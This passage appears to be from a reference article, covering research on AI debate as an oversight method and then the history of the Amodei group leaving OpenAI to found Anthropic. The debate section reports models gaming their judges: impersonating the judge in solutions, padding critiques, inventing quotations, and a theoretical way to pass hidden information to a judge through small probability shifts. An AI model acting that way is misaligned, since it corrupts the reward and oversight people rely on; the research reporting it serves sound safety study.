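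If the debate goes through three levels like this, Bob catches a lie with a probability of at least about 1 in 64. Repeating the debate around 300 times would catch Alice 99% of the time, even though the full argument has 99³, or about 970,000, claims at the bottom level. Under these rules honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does, while the 2025 rules guaranteed this only on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no rules can do substantially better without using information about how people reach their judgements, which no earlier theoretical work on debate had used.

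These guarantees all concern whether the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, showed mathematically that a debater can win with a correct verdict while serving another aim. Under the 2023 rules for uncertain judgements, debaters report probabilities. A debater could shift each figure by too little to lose the debate and, over many rounds, use the shifts to pass the judge information unrelated to the question. No one knows whether trained systems would do this.

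### Training with debate

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used debate to train a Gemini model at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems whose answers they could check. One copy of the model wrote a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker Gemini model decided whether the final answer was right. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, not to train the model. For comparison, they also trained the model without a critic.

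Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by adding comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7%, compared with a peak of 72.6% without one and 77.3% for training on the correct answers. Accuracy with a critic also stayed near its peak, which matters more in practice than the small gain, because on tasks without known answers nobody could tell when to stop training.

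The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer ones. The team fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them as real. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will usually end with a system exploiting the judge unless the rules restrict the players. These results count against the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for judges like these.

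In theory, debate gets its power from many rounds of argument, but most of the benefit measured so far comes from a single criticism. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models on programming and logic problems, without training them. A critic made the weaker model a better judge in three pairs, mainly by stopping it from accepting wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims instead of checking them. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues also found no benefit from letting the first model reply, except when they had weakened the judge.

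Debate now has stronger theoretical guarantees than it had in 2018, and there is some evidence that it works in training. But that evidence comes from mathematics problems, where developers could get better results by using the correct answers instead. Kenton and colleagues say the most important open question is whether the benefits carry over to tasks whose answers nobody can check automatically, the kind debate was meant for.

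## Why the group left and founded Anthropic

By the time Amodei left OpenAI, he had been quarrelling with its leaders for about three years. Most of the public detail comes from two accounts. The first is a *Wall Street Journal* investigation from March 2026, carried by To Vima, for which Keach Hagey and Berber Jin interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. The second is by Kevin Roose, who interviewed more than 150 people for a book and published his account in *The Atlantic* that September. Long Yue summarised it in Chinese in *A Split That Changed the AI Landscape*. Many of the reporters' sources are unnamed, and some had taken sides, so it matters which account each claim comes from.

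### Disputes from 2017 to 2019

The *Journal* traces the tension to 2016, before Amodei joined OpenAI, but the first dispute it reports inside the company was over layoffs. In 2017 Elon Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, asked Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever for a spreadsheet listing each employee and their contributions. Between 10% and 20% of the 60 staff were then laid off, one by one. Amodei thought this was needlessly cruel. One of those laid off later helped found Anthropic.

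OpenAI was also short of money. According to a timeline it later published, OpenAI realised in early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing. That July, Sutskever wrote that the hardware might cost less than $10 billion, still an enormous sum for a nonprofit of that size.

In the autumn, a policy adviser Amodei had hired suggested to OpenAI's leaders that the laboratory could coordinate AI companies and eventually work with the US government towards an international agreement on advanced AI. According to the *Journal*, Brockman saw this as a way to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which governments, Brockman said the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, so as not to destabilise the world order. That group includes Russia and China. Amodei considered the idea close to treason and thought about quitting.

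In Roose's version, which Long says relies on five people, Brockman and Sutskever wanted to auction the rights to OpenAI's future AGI. They expected governments to eventually take AGI from any private company, so they thought OpenAI might as well sell the rights first and use the money to build it. In December 2017 Amodei emailed them and other executives that the plan would make an arms race worse, might lead to human rights atrocities and would damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy.

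An OpenAI spokesperson told *The Atlantic* that the company had briefly considered turning itself into an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. The two sides may partly be describing the same discussions. According to QbitAI's *Inside Story of the Altman–Dario Falling-Out* (2026), another Chinese report on Roose's article, the idea started as a group of countries developing AGI together and sharing the benefits, then turned into countries paying to compete for early access.

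Al-Sibai's *Puppet Masters* reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on safety at OpenAI, has also described a planned bidding war between the American, Chinese and Russian governments, but he was repeating what several people had told him. Amodei's email is better evidence because he wrote it at the time. It shows that he took the proposal seriously enough to fight it, but not that OpenAI ever came close to a sale.

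Musk left in early 2018 and Altman took charge. Altman and Amodei agreed that the staff had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever after the layoffs. Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that those two would not be in charge, and Altman did. Then, in a meeting about who reported to whom, Amodei learned from Brockman that Altman had also promised Brockman and Sutskever that they could remove him if he did the job badly. The *Journal* reports that Amodei felt this conflicted with the promise to him. Altman could have kept both promises, because the power to remove him would not have put Brockman and Sutskever in charge. But the second promise gave the men Amodei didn't trust power over the man he was relying on.

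The next fight was over language models. Alec Radford had laid the groundwork for the GPT series, and Brockman wanted to join the project. Research director Dario Amodei wanted to keep him out. Altman lobbied for Brockman, but Daniela Amodei, who led the project with Radford, offered to resign from it rather than let him in. At a staff meeting, Dario listed reasons for excluding Brockman, including that Radford didn't want to work with him. Radford was mortified to have his preferences used in an argument between executives. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave in.

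In 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, and Amodei worried that the contract could undermine a promise in OpenAI's Charter. The Charter said that if another project that shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The most likely way to do that was for the other project to acquire OpenAI, so Amodei insisted that Microsoft should have no power to veto an acquisition. Altman told him that Microsoft wouldn't agree. According to Long, Amodei became convinced that Altman had given way to get the deal done, or had never raised the point, and had then lied to him about it. Long gives only Amodei's side and doesn't include Microsoft's account of what Altman asked for. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) also traces some of the group's distrust of Altman to the Microsoft deal.

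Amodei's own caution had caused friction over the same investment. Before GPT-3's training began, his safety team feared that the model might reach AGI, and this fear delayed Microsoft's money by several months, according to a profile in *The Information* that Z Finance translated into Chinese as *The "Abstract" Side of Anthropic's Founder* (2026).

### The break in 2020

Altman's promotion of Amodei in late 2019 was partly an agreement to end conflict. Altman told the board that Amodei would report directly to him and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei had promised not to disparage projects that other people wanted to pursue, even if he didn't believe in them.

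Altman called the Amodeis into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it. He said another senior executive had told him, so Daniela called in the executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, the *Journal* reports, and the Amodeis started shouting at him.

In March 2020 Altman asked the executives to review each other in writing. Brockman accused Daniela of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. Altman, who had seen the review beforehand, called it "tough but fair". Daniela answered it point by point, and the argument became so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw his review.

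Other colleagues were losing patience too. According to Z Finance, Amodei had made much of his team's code and many of its Slack channels private while OpenAI still encouraged staff to share their research. A former colleague complained to Roose that Amodei would say OpenAI had to do something because it was morally right, and that "because of safety" became a shortcut to winning any argument, which annoyed people on other teams.

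Amodei was keeping a record of times he thought Altman had misled him. When he asked which customers had been approved to test GPT-3 privately, Altman sent him a list, and Amodei said he later found a longer one. Altman also suggested giving access to the rapper Kanye West, but Jack Clark stopped this. Long writes that Amodei saw both episodes as further evidence that these were the wrong people to control AGI, though neither looks like a reason to resign.

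Roose reports that Amodei had thought about moving to DeepMind in 2019. Jared Kaplan suggested instead that everyone who cared about safety leave together and start a company. By late 2020 the seven founders were planning this in a private Slack channel called BATNA, a negotiators' abbreviation for the best option if talks fail.

Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman, according to the *Journal*. According to Long's retelling of Roose's account, Amodei also wanted the safety team to be able to veto new products. The *Journal* doesn't mention a veto, so the evidence for it is weaker. Long adds that Amodei expected Altman to refuse most of his conditions but hoped they would push Altman to compromise.

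When the talks failed, the group hired lawyers to negotiate what it called "the divorce". Under the terms Long describes, the group had a few weeks to recruit OpenAI staff, followed by a year without poaching. It could take some internal research documents, and both sides promised not to disparage each other in public.

Amodei announced the departures at an online staff meeting in December. Clark typed "I love you all" into the chat, and then OpenAI removed all seven from the call, cut off their email and Slack, and locked their laptops.

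OpenAI's public announcement on 29 December was much warmer. It said that Amodei and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. Altman looked forward to "a collaborative relationship", and Amodei said they all shared the goal of safe AGI. If both sides had already promised not to criticise each other, these statements are weak evidence that they parted on good terms.

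### Who left and who took over

| Who | When they left OpenAI | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Chris Olah | December 2020 | Founded Anthropic |
| Tom Henighan, Ben Mann | Around the end of 2020 | Joined Anthropic |
| Nicholas Joseph | January 2021 | Joined Anthropic |
| Amanda Askell | February 2021 | Joined Anthropic |
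| Paul Christiano | January 2021 | Founded the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit |

Several of these dates come from *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, an online discussion whose contributors pieced them together from tweets and LinkedIn profiles. The dates also explain why counts of the group differ. Anthropic had seven founders, the number Lercher (2026) uses in *7 frustrierte Ex-OpenAI-Angestellte gehen an die Börse*. Four more people followed in the next few weeks, bringing the total to eleven. The *Journal* counts the two Amodeis and "nearly a dozen other employees", which must include a few more early recruits. Some counts may also include people who left at the same time for other reasons, such as Jacob Jackson, who left to work on his own project.

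At OpenAI, Mira Murati took charge of research, products and partnerships, and safety became part of her job. She had led the launch of OpenAI's first commercial product, which gave outside developers access to GPT-3. OpenAI said the change would integrate safety more closely with research and products. Jan Leike arrived soon afterwards to lead the alignment team. He left for Anthropic in 2024 after criticising OpenAI's safety culture, as Goldman (2026) recounts in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*.

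### What Anthropic set out to do

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that divided AI companies into two kinds. He counted OpenAI among the market companies, which try to improve the world by selling useful products, eventually including AGI. Public-good companies do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market, so selling products was part of the plan from the start.

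Anthropic introduced itself in May 2021 as a safety and research company that would build reliable, interpretable and steerable AI systems. It had raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded work on the risks of AI. Other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Amodei said the company wanted to make its systems more capable as well as more reliable, and then deploy them. According to Long, in the plan Amodei wrote that year, he imagined a laboratory of about 50 people and thought AGI could be built for around $10 billion.

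### Safety, distrust or rivalry

The usual explanation for the split is that the founders thought OpenAI was neglecting safety as it became more commercial. Hao supports the part about safety, writing in *Empire of AI* that a particular view of AI safety, centred on the danger of AI escaping human control, played a critical role in the break. The disputes over the Charter and the reported veto fit this explanation well, as does Amodei's memo. Even OpenAI hinted at a difference over products in its announcement.

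Commercialization is a less certain cause of the departures. Roose reports that Amodei disliked the decision to commercialize OpenAI, but Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that he did not leave because of commercialization or the Microsoft deal. He pointed out that he had helped build and commercialize GPT-3, and said his concern was how a company went about it. His memo supports this account, since it left a quarter of the ideal company to the market.

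Another explanation is that the founders didn't trust Altman. Amodei emphasised this in an interview in June 2026. A few months earlier he had written on Slack that OpenAI's dealings with the Pentagon fitted "a pattern of behavior that I've seen often from Sam Altman". Summarising Roose's views in *How to think about the AI gods*, VandeHei (2026) reports that many former colleagues accuse Altman of telling different people different things. The promises of 2018 are an example, as is the accusation in the conference room, if the *Journal*'s sources remember it correctly. But most of the examples come from people who had fallen out with Altman, and Amodei now runs a rival company.

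The *Journal* adds a third explanation, rivalry over power and credit. Amodei felt that Altman played down his role. He resented Brockman for discussing the Charter on a podcast when Amodei had contributed more to it. In 2018 he was angry to discover that Brockman and Altman were about to meet Barack Obama without him. He asked for a promotion and got equal publicity written into its terms.

Brockman traces the split to a difference in philosophy. In early 2016, before Amodei joined OpenAI, he and Brockman argued about AI with Holden Karnofsky, who later married Daniela and sat on OpenAI's board. Brockman thought AI developers should tell the whole American public what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky doubted it was wise to broadcast the boldest predictions, and Amodei wanted to tell the government first. Brockman concluded that they didn't want the public to know, and later saw this as a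 basic difference between the two companies. According to Long, some OpenAI employees call the Amodeis power-hungry and hypocritical.

Besides concern about safety, the founders shared close working ties with Amodei and a belief in scaling, which made a new company that trained large models look worthwhile. Concern about safety doesn't by itself explain who joined Anthropic, because Christiano cared about it as much as anyone and didn't join, while Leike chose to work on safety at OpenAI just as the others were leaving. Rivalry explains a good deal about Amodei and Brockman, but much less about the people who left with Amodei, such as Olah and McCandlish, who had no obvious stake in who met Obama.

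Distrust of Altman was probably the main reason these disagreements led the group to leave. People who disagree with their leaders about safety can stay and argue, as Amodei did for three years, if they trust those leaders to keep their agreements. Amodei's last demand, to report to the board, would have let him go around Altman. It would also have given him more power, so his critics can read it as ambition, and the demand alone isn't enough to tell whether distrust or ambition was behind it.

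### A second company in the race

The main criticism of the split is that it made the danger worse, because people who feared a race to build AGI left one competitor and created another. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) opens by suggesting that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the two companies' rivalry. OpenAI employees similarly accuse the Amodeis of warning about AI while speeding up its development.

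Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need access to them. It also hopes that a careful company at the frontier can influence the rest of the industry. Amodei has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction and urged his colleagues to keep it secret. Once the principle was known, Szilard decided that America had to build the bomb before Nazi Germany did. VandeHei says it is unclear whether China or Altman takes Germany's place in Amodei's comparison.

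Anthropic didn't start the consumer chatbot boom. It had trained an early version of Claude by the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research, and released Claude to the public only after ChatGPT had come out. Still, having a capable rival may have made OpenAI hurry.

The defence has become harder to make as Anthropic has grown. The need to study powerful models might justify the 50-person laboratory that Amodei imagined, but it doesn't by itself justify the company that *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes, which is public, worth $1 trillion and losing allies in the safety movement. To justify a company like that, Anthropic has to argue that others would build equally powerful systems anyway and take less care. Amodei's group had used the same argument for scaling at OpenAI, and by leaving they made it easier for OpenAI to use too, because OpenAI now had another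 rival. Daniela Amodei told Roose that Anthropic's leaders worry that they might accidentally make things worse.
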